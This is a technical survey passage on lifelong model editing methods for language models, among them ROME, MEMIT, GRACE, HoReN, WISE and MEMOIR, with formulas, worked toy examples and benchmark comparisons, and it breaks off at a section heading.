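# Lifelong model editing: methods built to survive thousands of sequential edits

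## What a sequential edit is and how ordinary editing breaks down

Model editing changes single facts in a trained language model by directly altering a small part of the model, without retraining it. A model's knowledge ends with its training data, and some of what it learned from that data was wrong, but retraining costs far too much to justify for a single change, such as a new prime minister. Lifelong model editing, which many papers call sequential or continual editing, is harder because corrections keep arriving for as long as the model is in use, and each one is applied to a model that already carries all the earlier ones. The best-known early methods handle one fact well but ruin the model somewhere between the tens and the low thousands of edits. Lifelong methods are meant to keep working through thousands.

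### Edits, sequences and batches

An edit is one requested change to what a model outputs. Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and the edit replaces the object. For example, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) changes (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball) to (Michael Jordan, plays sport, baseball). After the edit, the model should complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". The new fact is deliberately false because if the model already gave that answer, the test wouldn't show whether the edit worked. Each edit also covers only one direction, so "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" count as two separate requests.

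The older way to test a method was to make an edit, measure its effect, undo it and go on to the next. Sequential editing drops the undoing. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, who found most methods harmless for only a few dozen edits, write it as

Mₜ = E(Mₜ₋₁, Sₜ)

At each step t, the editing method E applies a set S of new edits to the model from the previous step. The number of edits in S is the batch size. A count of 2,000 edits may therefore mean 2,000 separate weight updates, 20 updates of 100 edits each, or a single update that fits all the edits jointly. These tests differ greatly in difficulty because each update can damage the model further.

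### A layer as a store of keys and values

Editing needs a place to write. A transformer, the usual design of a language model, is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which works on each word's vector separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the feed-forward part has almost the same form as a key-value memory, a table that returns a stored content for a given address. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied this view to the second weight matrix of the feed-forward part, W. Its input vector k is the key, its output vector v is the value, and

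v = W k

For a fact about a person, the key is the input at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the person's name, and the value carries information about that person to later layers.

The same team had some evidence for the location. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored internal states one at a time to see which ones raised that probability again. Restoring the feed-forward output at the last token of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, in the middle layers, compared with 1.6 points for the attention output at the same token.

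Two-number vectors are enough to show the arithmetic. The first number of a value stands for basketball and the second for baseball. Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 0), Michael Jordan's key is (1, 0), and Kobe Bryant's key is (0.5, 1). Jordan's key gives 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 for basketball and 0 for baseball. Bryant's key gives 2×0.5 + 1×1 = 2 for basketball and 0 for baseball, so W links both men to basketball. Real keys have thousands of entries, but one matrix still holds many facts, and the keys of related subjects still overlap.

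### ROME and MEMIT

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method that Meng, Bau and colleagues proposed, changes one such matrix in one layer. It gets the key by averaging the matrix's input for the name over 50 short random lead-ins. It finds by gradient descent a value v that would make the model answer "baseball" while leaving its continuation of "Michael Jordan is a" much as before. A closed formula then writes the pair into the weights:

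W′ = W + (v − W k) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The term v − Wk is the wanted output minus the current one. The row vector (C⁻¹k)ᵀ determines which inputs the change affects. C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse reduces the change along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. Dividing by kᵀC⁻¹k scales the change so that W′k equals v exactly. In the toy case, with C left out, moving Jordan's output to (0, 2) changes the rows of W to (0, 1) and (2, 0).

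MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, fits many facts in one update and fits none of them exactly. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, describe the two methods as forms of one objective, which is to preserve the old and memorize the new. ROME makes memorizing a hard constraint; MEMIT makes it a squared error that competes with the error on old keys. For sequential use, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, give MEMIT's update as

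Δ = R K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

and the new matrix is W + Δ. K₁ holds the keys of the new batch side by side, and R holds their gaps. The product R K₁ᵀ pushes the outputs for those keys toward their targets, and the inverse shrinks the push in directions that other keys use. K₀K₀ᵀ stands for the model's original knowledge. Nobody can list the keys that a model learned in training, so MEMIT estimates this term from a sample of text and multiplies the average by a weight λ, typically 15,000. KₚKₚᵀ does the same job for facts from earlier updates. K₁K₁ᵀ keeps the correction from overshooting, above all where the new keys overlap.

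For a single edit to an unedited model, the update closes a fraction a/(1 + a) of the gap, where a = kᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹k. This fraction is always below one, and a larger λ lowers it. MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters), so no single matrix has to hold the whole change.

The Kₚ term was added later. MEMIT was originally designed for one large batch and kept no record of earlier edits, and the name MEMIT now covers both versions. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the variants separately. In its runs, update rules with a record of past edits lasted for thousands of edits, while those without one typically degraded after a few hundred.

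### How papers score an edit

Three scores are standard for judging edits, though their names vary between papers. Reliability (or efficacy) is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit, such as "baseball" for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Generalization is how often it gives the new answer when that prompt is reworded, for example as "What sport does Michael Jordan play professionally?" Locality (or specificity) is how often its answers to unrelated prompts stay the same, such as "basketball" for "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?"

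Most papers run these tests on two datasets. ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) consists of questions about true facts, such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?" Meng and colleagues, who designed ROME, used 10,000 of its records, each with one fact, one rewording and one unrelated fact, and counted an answer as correct only if it was the model's top choice. ZsRE's locality test is weak because the unrelated fact can come from anywhere, while an edit mostly damages facts closely related to the edited one. Meng and colleagues judged the score a poor measure of harm to the model.

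They built CounterFact as a harder test. It has 21,919 records of false facts, each with two rewordings and ten prompts about nearby subjects for whom the original answer still holds. The usual CounterFact score counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, even if the model would actually answer something else. A wrecked model with no preference between the two objects will therefore score about 50% rather than zero. Liu and colleagues count an edit as successful only if the new object is the model's top answer, so percentages from two papers can differ just because of the scoring method.

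### Why errors add up

After Jordan's edit, the toy matrix has rows (0, 1) and (2, 0), and Jordan's output is correct. But because Bryant's key overlaps with Jordan's, the edit has also moved Bryant's output from (2, 0) to (1, 1), halfway to baseball. A second edit with the same formula can return Bryant's output to (2, 0), but it moves Jordan's from (0, 2) to (0.4, 1.6). This undoes a fifth of the first edit, and a third edit would start from the resulting matrix. Fitting both facts at once avoids the problem, because the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (2, −1) gives both answers exactly.

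In a full-size model, the statistic C reduces this leak but does not stop it. Under ROME, the output for any other key k′ moves by the edit's gap times kᵀC⁻¹k′ / kᵀC⁻¹k, which is zero only if the two keys are orthogonal under C⁻¹. Each shift may be tiny, but the next edit starts from the shifted matrix, computes its gap from the shifted outputs, and adds more shifts. MEMIT also edits several layers in a row, and changing a lower layer alters the keys that reach the higher ones, so the K₀ estimated from sample text gradually stops matching the edited model's keys.

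Measurements at scale agree with the toy case. Meng and colleagues put 10,000 CounterFact edits into GPT-J. MEMIT, applying them all in one batch, scored 98.9% on reliability, 88.6% on generalization and 73.7% on locality, where the unedited model scored 83.5%. ROME, making one edit per update, ended at 50.2%, 50.4% and 50.2%, about what chance would give. Because those runs differ in method as well as batch size, a closer comparison comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested batch and one-at-a-time editing within one family of methods on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. Batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits, while at one edit per update both MEMIT and AlphaEdit (a variant of MEMIT that Fang and colleagues designed for long sequences) failed after 2,000. Yet when Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made 2,000 edits in 20 batches of 100, AlphaEdit held up about as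 well as its designers had reported, so an edit count is hard to interpret without the batch size.

Liu and colleagues argue that this loss is avoidable even when edits are made one at a time. They derive a sequential update that produces the same matrix as a joint fit of all the edits so far. It keeps a running total of kkᵀ over all keys and computes each new fact's key and target with a saved copy of the original weights, so that damage from earlier edits doesn't affect the target. On Qwen3-8B, with 10,000 CounterFact edits at one per update, the success rate was 98.8% after the first 1,000 edits and 91.3% at the end. The team was testing its own method, however, and locality was poor throughout. By their count, fewer than one in eight unrelated prompts kept its original answer even at 1,000 edits. The proof also covers only a single edited layer, or several layers with independent targets,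 which excludes MEMIT's usual way of spreading a change across layers. Still, the result suggests that much of the loss comes from what the standard update rules leave out.

One proposed cause of the eventual collapse is growth in the norm, or overall size, of the edited matrices. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports more than tenfold growth for MEMIT on Llama3-8B.

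### Gradual and catastrophic forgetting

The usual description of the breakdown comes from Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. They edited GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are now small and dated, so the exact counts are mainly of historical interest, but the design was careful for its time. They drew four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts, with no subject repeated within a set, and applied the facts one by one with ROME. For MEMIT they extended one set to 2,000 facts, also applied one at a time. As the edits accumulated, they checked whether each new edit worked, how many earlier edits the model had lost, and how well it did on four tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, with 200 examples per task. They didn't use ZsRE because, after a successful edit in question form, the model failed about 70% of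 the time to give the new answer when the same fact was presented as a sentence to complete.

ROME declined in two phases, which Gupta and colleagues named gradual and catastrophic forgetting. In the gradual phase, nearly every new edit succeeded, so the success rate alone did not reveal the decline. Meanwhile, locality fell steadily, the model forgot earlier edits a few at a time, and its GLUE scores dropped. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits depending on the sample, a single update made the model lose almost all the earlier edits and fail at all four GLUE tasks. Soon after, new edits stopped working too. MEMIT went through the same phases more slowly. Its catastrophic phase began at about 1,400 edits, and it lost roughly a third as many earlier facts as ROME. Under MEMIT, GPT-J kept its GLUE performance during the gradual phase, but GPT2-XL lost the ability to detect paraphrases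 long before the catastrophic phase.

Accumulated small errors only partly explain ROME's collapse. Gupta and colleagues took the edits at which ROME had broken the model and applied each one on its own to an untouched copy, which broke immediately. These "disabling edits" moved the edited layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as a normal edit did. They point to a defect in how ROME handles certain facts, so the early collapses exaggerate how fast accumulation alone ruins a model. Under MEMIT, the fact at the breaking point did no such harm when it was edited first. MEMIT's collapse depended on the earlier edits, so it is a clearer example of errors adding up. The study did not test larger batches, chat models or models above 6 billion parameters.

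A lifelong method has to prevent both kinds of forgetting and still make the model learn each new fact, under rewordings as well as under the original prompt. It must preserve earlier edits, which neither ROME's formula nor MEMIT's original one has a term for. It must also leave everything else unchanged, from Kobe Bryant's sport to the ability to tell a positive film review from a negative one. These demands conflict in the formulas. ROME fits the new fact exactly, regardless of the effect on overlapping keys, while a larger λ in MEMIT protects old knowledge by fitting the new fact less well.

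## Codebook adapters: storing each edit outside the weights

A codebook adapter stores edits in a separate list attached to one layer, without changing the weights that ROME and MEMIT overwrite. It acts only when an input resembles one that has already been corrected. The best-known design is GRACE (General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing). *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduces it as a method for making thousands of edits one at a time. GRACE is designed to let an operator correct a deployed model using only the prompt and the right answer, without rewordings of the question or access to the training data.

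### How GRACE stores and finds an edit

The operator chooses one layer, and GRACE attaches an empty codebook to it. Each entry added to the codebook holds a key, a value, a radius and the corrected answer. The key is the activation (a vector of numbers) that reaches the chosen layer when the model reads the prompt it answered wrongly. GRACE stores the key without training it. The value is a vector that replaces the layer's output, though in a GPT-style model it does so only at the last token of the prompt. GRACE trains the value by gradient descent so that the model gives the corrected answer, using up to 100 steps in the original experiments. The model's weights stay frozen throughout.

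At inference, GRACE measures the distance d from the incoming activation h to every key and picks the nearest key, kᵢ, with its value vᵢ and radius εᵢ. If f is the original layer, then

output = vᵢ if d(h, kᵢ) < εᵢ, and f(h) otherwise

The same distance decides what happens when a new edit arrives. GRACE has one setting of its own, the starting radius ε₀, and three rules:

- If the codebook is empty, or d > εᵢ + ε₀, GRACE trains a value and adds a new entry with radius ε₀.
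- If d ≤ εᵢ + ε₀ and the nearest entry already gives the wanted answer, GRACE adds nothing and widens that entry's radius to εᵢ + ε₀.
- If d ≤ εᵢ + ε₀ and the nearest entry gives a different answer, GRACE adds a new entry and sets both radii to d/2, so that the two regions touch without overlapping.

Suppose activations lie on a line and ε₀ is 1. The prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" is at 0, and the first edit gives it the answer "baseball" and a radius of 1. The rewording "What sport does Michael Jordan play professionally?" is at −1.6, outside the radius, so the model still answers "basketball" and the operator sends a second correction. The distance of 1.6 is less than 1 + 1 and both edits have the same target answer, so GRACE widens the radius to 2. The rewording now gets the answer "baseball" without any new training.

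But "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of" is 1.5 from Jordan's key, within the wider radius, so the model starts to answer "baseball" for Bryant. When the operator corrects this to "basketball", the two answers differ, so GRACE adds an entry for Bryant and cuts both radii to 0.75. Both original prompts now get the right answer. Jordan's rewording, still 1.6 from its key, is outside the radius again, and the model goes back to answering "basketball". The second edit is lost, although no weight has changed and the stored value is intact.

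### The case for leaving the weights alone

For an input outside every radius, the output is exactly what the original model would produce, however many entries the codebook has. MEMIT, which uses a sample of text to preserve the model's behavior, can only approximate this. Later edits can shrink the radius within which a stored value applies, but they cannot distort the value through shared weights, as they do under ROME. An operator can read the codebook, see which prompts an entry has answered, and delete an entry to undo its edit.

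Results from long edit sequences support this. In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) made 10,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B. At the end, GRACE had a reliability of 0.99 and a locality of 1.00, while AlphaEdit had fallen to 0.21 and 0.02. But ZsRE's locality test is weak and particularly favorable to GRACE. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) point out in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* that the test's unrelated questions share little wording with the edits, so they seldom land near a key.

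The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the edits themselves work. In the HoReN tests on two larger models, GRACE had perfect locality, but its reliability was only about 0.60 on GPT-OSS-20B and 0.43 on the 32-billion-parameter SEA-LION. A value at one layer has to control the whole answer, and gradient descent doesn't always find one that does. Hartvigsen and colleagues had already seen this when they edited a late layer of T5, and they noted that when an entry fails, even the identical prompt needs another edit.

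### The original experiments

Hartvigsen and colleagues corrected mistakes that models had really made, instead of inserting false facts as CounterFact does. They used three small models, each with its own task:

- T5, with 60 million parameters, answered ZsRE questions. The edits came from 200 questions with five phrasings each.
- BERT, with about 110 million parameters, sorted US Supreme Court rulings by topic. It had learned from cases up to 1982, and the edits came from cases between 1991 and 2009, by which time the labeling had shifted. The team relabeled some training cases to make the shift larger.
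- GPT2-XL had to learn true sentences from Wikipedia in place of 1,392 sentences that GPT-3 had made up while writing biographies.

After the last edit, they tested each model on data from its original task and on all the edits. They scored T5 by F1, which measures overlap with the right answer, and BERT by accuracy. For GPT2-XL they used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

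| Method | T5: old data / edits | BERT: old data / edits | GPT2-XL: old data / edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0.72 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 16.0 / 132.7 |
| Fine-tuning on each error | 0.56 / 0.82 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 1,449 / 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with periodic retraining on past edits | 0.27 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.83 | 2,394 / 35.3 |
| ROME | not run | not run | 30.3 / 103.8 |
| GRACE | 0.69 / 0.96 | 0.81 / 0.82 | 15.8 / 7.1 |

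GRACE had the best balance on all three tasks, but some of the other methods were at a disadvantage. MEND, a learned editor that normally trains on example edits beforehand, had to learn from the stream of errors and scored about 0.26 on both halves of the T5 task. This setup is fair for the operator Hartvigsen and colleagues had in mind, but the score is little evidence of how well MEND works when used as designed.

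The BERT result also shows the limit of the guarantee, which is exact but covers only inputs outside every entry's radius. Accuracy on old cases fell from 0.99 to 0.81 after 381 edits. Since the weights were frozen, the whole loss must come from old documents that landed inside some entry's radius. The guarantee is therefore less useful when the radii cover much of what people ask.

The number of keys GRACE stored depended on how often answers repeated, because it can widen a key's radius to cover a new edit only when the answers match. T5 needed 137 keys for 1,000 edits, since rewordings of one question have the same answer and can share a key. BERT needed 252 keys for 381 edits. GPT2-XL needed 1,341 keys for 1,392 edits because nearly every corrected sentence was unique.

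### Radius against generalization

In the T5 test, all five phrasings of each question were in the stream of possible edits, so GRACE could correct every phrasing that went wrong. Its score of 0.96 on edits is therefore not evidence of generalization. Later papers usually edit one prompt per fact and then test a rewording that GRACE has never seen, and the results are much worse. In the HoReN tests, GRACE's generalization on LLaMA-3.1-8B stayed at 0.05 or 0.06 from 100 edits to 10,000, so the size of the codebook doesn't explain the low scores. When Rizwan and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7b, GRACE at their settings corrected the exact prompts but almost none of the rewordings. Its reliability was 1.000, its generalization 0.002 and its locality 0.997.

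Hartvigsen and colleagues tested unseen rewordings in separate runs on T5 that took up to 5,000 edits. They split the phrasings of each question between the edits and a held-out set. Scores on the held-out phrasings rose steadily, but by then GRACE had often already received other phrasings of the same question. In a run of 1,000 inputs with a small starting radius of 0.1, 60% of the held-out phrasings eventually fell within the radius of some codebook entry, but the codebook grew to 547 entries. Larger starting radii gave better generalization and fewer entries but lowered the scores on T5's original task. GRACE worked better at layers in the middle of T5's encoder than at the first or last.

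Choosing the radius well doesn't always solve the problem, because unrelated prompts often lie closer to the key than rewordings do. Any radius wide enough to include the rewording then also includes the unrelated prompt. Rizwan and colleagues compared the distances between the activations of an edit prompt from CounterFact, a rewording of it, and an unrelated prompt with many of the same words. For the edit "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", the prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is" can lie closer than "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". In the second layer, which they chose because shared words had relatively little influence there, the unrelated prompt was closer in 46% of test cases for T5-small, 11% for Llama-2-7b and 10% for GPT2-XL.

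Those percentages don't fully explain a generalization of 0.002, because on Llama-2-7b some radius would have separated the two prompts in nearly 90% of cases. But GRACE starts every entry with the same radius, while the distance between a prompt and its rewordings varies by fact. Rizwan and colleagues attribute the near-zero score to a very small radius, which excludes rewordings as well as unrelated prompts. Their T5-small run on ZsRE showed the opposite pattern, with a generalization of 0.993 and a locality of 0.730.

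Adding the rewordings as further edits, the obvious workaround, brings back the problem from the toy example. Rizwan and colleagues used the codebook rules that GRACE shares with MELO, a later adapter, and needed more than 1,500 entries for 300 CounterFact edits. The rules shrank 268 radii because of conflicts, and 301 keys stopped working.

Even if every rewording matched the right key, the edits would remain isolated from one another. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, changing a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID does not change its answer about the second-to-last one. Other updating methods have the same problem. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) tested twelve ways of updating a model with new results from cancer trials, including GRACE, weight editing, further training and retrieval. None meaningfully improved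 performance on questions that required reasoning with the new result or applying it in a treatment recommendation.

### The cost of looking things up

The adapter checks every query against the codebook, including the great majority unrelated to any edit. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured a 1.32x slowdown on T5, which stayed flat up to about 4,500 entries because a GPU compares a query with all keys at once. They expected this to hold until the codebook no longer fits in memory.

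Later measurements are less favorable. Rizwan and colleagues found that the time to find the right key in MELO's codebook rose from about 0.3 milliseconds at 50 edits to 2.1 at 300, which is still small compared with the time a large model takes to answer. In the HoReN tests, Fang and colleagues timed whole queries after 1,000 edits. LLaMA-3.1-8B took 100 milliseconds with GRACE and 30 with AlphaEdit, and the 32-billion-parameter model took 330 and 90. Some of that gap may be due to the code rather than the method, since comparing 1,000 keys takes little computation compared with a pass through the model. Storage is a smaller concern. The values for 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B come to about 4.1 million numbers, roughly 0.05% of the model's size, though the keys need additional space and the total grows with every entry.

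A codebook also makes the model harder to serve. A weight edit leaves the format of the weights unchanged, so the same software can run the edited model. A codebook needs software that can stop at one layer, read the activation, search the list and overwrite the output, separately for each request in a batch. The codebook works only with the weights it was built for. If the developer releases an updated model, its activations will differ, and the operator has to rebuild the keys and values from the original edits.

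### Better keys

Rizwan and colleagues tried to correct the distances with PENME, which passes each activation through a small two-layer network before comparing it with the keys. They train this network to pull an edit and its rewordings together and to push unrelated prompts at least a fixed distance away. Each edit then gets one entry with its own radius, set slightly larger than the distance to its farthest training rewording. With this network, no test case on Llama-2-7b had the unrelated prompt closer to the edit than the rewording. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, generalization was 0.906 and locality was 0.869.

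PENME gives up some of GRACE's advantages. It needs rewordings and unrelated prompts to train on, and ChatGPT wrote some of the rewordings. In the main test, the researchers trained the network on all the edits at once. When they trained it on 2,000 other facts and then added edits one by one, generalization on Llama-2-7b fell to 0.818, while locality was unchanged. The reliability of 1.000 is also less meaningful than it is for GRACE, because this version of PENME stores the answer as text. When a prompt matches, it stops the model and returns that text instead of having the model generate the answer.

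HoReN keeps GRACE's frozen weights and trained values and changes only the comparison. It averages the activations of roughly the last 60% of the prompt's tokens and scales the result to length one, so that only its direction counts. Fang and colleagues argue that direction identifies the fact, while length varies with the wording. HoReN then moves the query q slightly toward the stored keys K before looking for a match:

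m = normalize(softmax(β q Kᵀ) K)

q′ = normalize((1 − γ) q + γ m)

The vector m is an average of all the keys, weighted toward those most similar to the query. With β at 20 and γ at 0.1, a query that resembles one key moves toward it, while a query that resembles none in particular should move little. HoReN updates the query only once, because repeating the update until it settles would pull every query, even unrelated ones, toward some stored key. The updated query q′ matches the nearest key if the cosine between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) exceeds a threshold, which is 0.85 for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

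At 1,000 ZsRE edits on that model, scaling to length one raised generalization from 0.07 to 0.33, and the extra step raised it to 0.93, with locality at 0.99 or above. The second gain is surprisingly large, since the step only raises a cosine of 0.82 to about 0.85 when one key dominates the average. Lowering the threshold slightly would have nearly the same effect on that query. Fang and colleagues held the threshold fixed in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depended on the extra step.

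Their longest run continued to 50,000 edits. Reliability stayed above 0.99 and generalization above 0.91, but locality fell from 1.00 to 0.89. On WikiBigEdit, a benchmark whose locality questions concern the same subjects as the edits, locality was 0.63 after only 3,000 edits, compared with 0.17 for AlphaEdit. PENME and HoReN both show that a codebook can recognize rewordings, at least in their designers' own tests. They do this by letting the codebook answer more of the inputs, which lowers locality from the near-perfect level that GRACE had on the same kinds of test.

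## Side memories: routing edited questions to a second set of weights

A side memory is a second set of weights that holds the edits. The model uses it only for prompts that seem to concern an edit, and answers everything else with its original weights. The side memory is trained, as weights are in ROME and MEMIT, in the hope that the model will give the new answer under wordings it has never seen. The original weights stay frozen, as in GRACE, so that unrelated prompts keep their answers. WISE and MEMOIR are the main examples. EngramEdit, from 2026, is related but edits a memory that some newer models already contain.

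### The argument for separate weights

In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that no earlier method achieves reliability, generalization and locality together over a long run of edits, a problem they call the "impossible triangle". They trace it to where each method stores its edits. Edits written into the model's own weights conflict with its old knowledge and with one another. GRACE avoids these conflicts, but it recognizes a prompt by the activation at its last token, which is a poor guide to the prompt's meaning in GPT-style models. SERAC, an older method, trained a separate small model to answer edited questions and a classifier to identify them. Wang and colleagues think such a model is too small to apply a fact to new wordings as well as the large model can. They conclude that edits need trainable weights of the same kind as the large model's, stored separately from the originals.

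The triangle is a pattern inferred from test results, and nobody has proved it. HoReN later did well on all three measures with the model's weights frozen, so a method can generalize without training a whole matrix. The evidence against small separate models is also weak. In the WISE tests, a version of SERAC had a reliability of only 0.03 after 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B. *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025), from a separate team, reported 0.57 for the same method on the same model.

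### How WISE routes a prompt

WISE copies the second feed-forward matrix W of one layer. The copy, Wₛ, is the side memory. Every edit goes into it by gradient descent, while W stays as it was. For an input with key k, WISE measures how far the two matrices disagree:

r = ‖(Wₛ − W) k‖₂

output = Wₛ k if r > ε, and W k otherwise

Training on an edit changes Wₛ mainly in the directions that the edit's key uses, so a high score suggests that the prompt concerns an edit. In the toy example from the first section, Wₛ has rows (0, 1) and (2, 0) after Jordan's edit, while W still has (2, 1) and (0, 0). Jordan's key gives a score of about 2.8 and Bryant's about 1.4. A threshold of 2 therefore sends Jordan's prompt to the side memory and leaves Bryant's with the original matrix, which still gives "basketball".

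WISE sets ε to the lowest score that any edit has had so far, so the threshold can only fall. If a later edit had a score of 1.2, Bryant's prompt would start going to the side memory as well, where the output is halfway to baseball. WISE therefore adds a routing loss to the usual loss for the new answer. For an edited prompt e and an unrelated prompt u, it is

L = max(0, r(u) − α) + max(0, β − r(e)) + max(0, γ − (r(e) − r(u)))

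The first term is zero when the unrelated prompt scores below α, the second is zero when the edited prompt scores above β, and the third is zero when the gap between the two scores is at least γ. Wang and colleagues set α to 5, β to 20 and γ to 10. With these values, the third term can be nonzero only when at least one of the other two is also nonzero.

After 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B, adding the loss raised WISE's locality from 0.72 to 1.00 but lowered its reliability from 0.84 to 0.77. WISE's performance also depends on which layer it edits. It uses layer 27 of LLaMA-2-7B, whose layers run from 0 to 31. Editing the earliest layers or the last one was ineffective, and locality fell as low as 0.10.

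### Shards and merging

One matrix can't absorb edits without limit, because later ones overwrite earlier ones. But Wang and colleagues also expect a few edits spread over a whole matrix to overfit. Their compromise is to divide the edits into n shards, make a copy of the side memory for each, and allow each shard to change only a random fraction ρ of the weights. For shard j, the update is

Wⱼ ← Wⱼ − η (Mⱼ ⊙ gⱼ)

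where η is the learning rate, gⱼ is the gradient, and Mⱼ is a random mask of zeros and ones that blocks most of the change (⊙ multiplies entry by entry). In the main tests n was 2 and ρ was 0.2, so 1,000 edits became two shards of 500, each confined to a fifth of the matrix.

WISE then merges the copies into one matrix:

Wₛ = W + Ties(W₁ − W, …, Wₙ − W)

Ties, an existing method for combining models, drops the smallest changes, picks a sign for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. If one shard raised a weight by 0.4 and the other lowered it by 0.1, plain averaging would raise it by 0.15, while Ties would raise it by the full 0.4. In a test with 100 edits, Ties gave a reliability of 0.85, compared with 0.63 for plain averaging.

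When ρ is 0.2, two random masks share ρ², or 4%, of the weights. With five shards at this ρ, removing the overlap lowered reliability after 1,000 edits from 0.73 to 0.64, even though conflicts can arise only in the shared weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared weights anchor the copies to one another and make them easier to merge.

The variant WISE-Retrieve skips the final merge. It keeps several side memories, computes the score r for each, and uses the one with the highest score if that score exceeds the threshold.

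### Results for WISE

Wang and colleagues edited LLaMA-2-7B on ZsRE, one edit per update, and tested it after the last edit. In the last column, MEMIT instead fitted all the facts in a single update. FT-EWC is fine-tuning with a penalty on changing weights that earlier edits relied on. Each cell gives reliability, generalization and locality.

| Edits | WISE | GRACE | FT-EWC | MEMIT, one at a time | MEMIT, one joint update |
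|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 / 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.95 / 0.02 | 0.84 / 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.81 / 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.94 / 0.88 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.16 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 0.76 / 0.01 | 0.58 / 0.58 / 0.85 | 0.75 / 0.72 / 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.90 / 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.15 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.74 / 0.08 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.76 / 0.68 / 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 / 0.72 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.08 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.69 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.69 / 0.65 / 0.62 |

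WISE had the best average of the three scores from 10 edits on, but by 1,000 edits it had lost about a fifth of its reliability, so it hardly avoids the trade-off among them. The most informative comparison is with FT-EWC, which changed the model's own weights. FT-EWC learned the edits about as well as WISE did but changed nearly all of the model's answers to unrelated questions, so the side memory's advantage was almost entirely in locality.

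WISE also did better than GRACE on long corrections. The same team reused 600 of the biography corrections from the GRACE experiments. LLaMA-2-7B ended with a perplexity of 3.1 on the corrected sentences under WISE and 9.3 under GRACE. GRACE trains only a single stored vector for each edit, which may be too small to produce a whole sentence.

### How MEMOIR stores and recalls an edit

MEMOIR also adds a second matrix to one layer, but this matrix starts at zero, and its output is added to the original output instead of replacing it:

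output = W k + Wₘ (m ⊙ k)

Wₘ is the residual memory, and m is a mask of zeros and ones that depends on the prompt. Wherever m is zero, the corresponding column of Wₘ adds nothing to the output and receives no gradient, so each edit changes only the columns its mask selects.

To build the mask, MEMOIR averages the layer's input over all the tokens of the prompt and subtracts the average for 100 unrelated prompts. It marks the largest entries, 4,096 out of 14,336 in LLaMA-3-8B, then moves the marks to other positions with a fixed random permutation. Similar prompts have similar large entries, so their masks are similar too. The permutation keeps edits away from the columns that the strongest features would otherwise repeatedly select.

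Suppose inputs have six entries and the mask keeps two. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the largest entries are 1 and 4, which the permutation moves to columns 3 and 6. The edit changes only those columns, and MEMOIR stores the mask. For a rewording of the prompt, the largest entries are 1 and 5, which the permutation moves to columns 3 and 2. The two masks share one of their two columns, so their overlap is 0.5.

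At inference, MEMOIR compares the prompt's mask with every stored mask and selects the one with the greatest overlap. If the overlap reaches a threshold τ, which is 0.4 for LLaMA-3, MEMOIR applies the stored mask in place of the prompt's own. The rewording in the example therefore uses columns 3 and 6, the same columns as the edited prompt. If no stored mask reaches the threshold, MEMOIR switches off the residual memory and the model gives its original answer.

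Wang and colleagues tested these parts on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct after 1,000 ZsRE edits. The full method scored 0.94 for reliability, 0.85 for generalization and 1.00 for locality. When each prompt used its own mask and the memory was always on, generalization fell to 0.77 and locality to 0.68. When they assigned each distinct prompt a fixed random mask, reliability was 0.95 but generalization fell to 0.31. That is close to GRACE's pattern, even though the edits were in trained weights. So training weights isn't enough for generalization if the method can't find the right ones for a reworded prompt.

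### MEMOIR against WISE, GRACE and AlphaEdit

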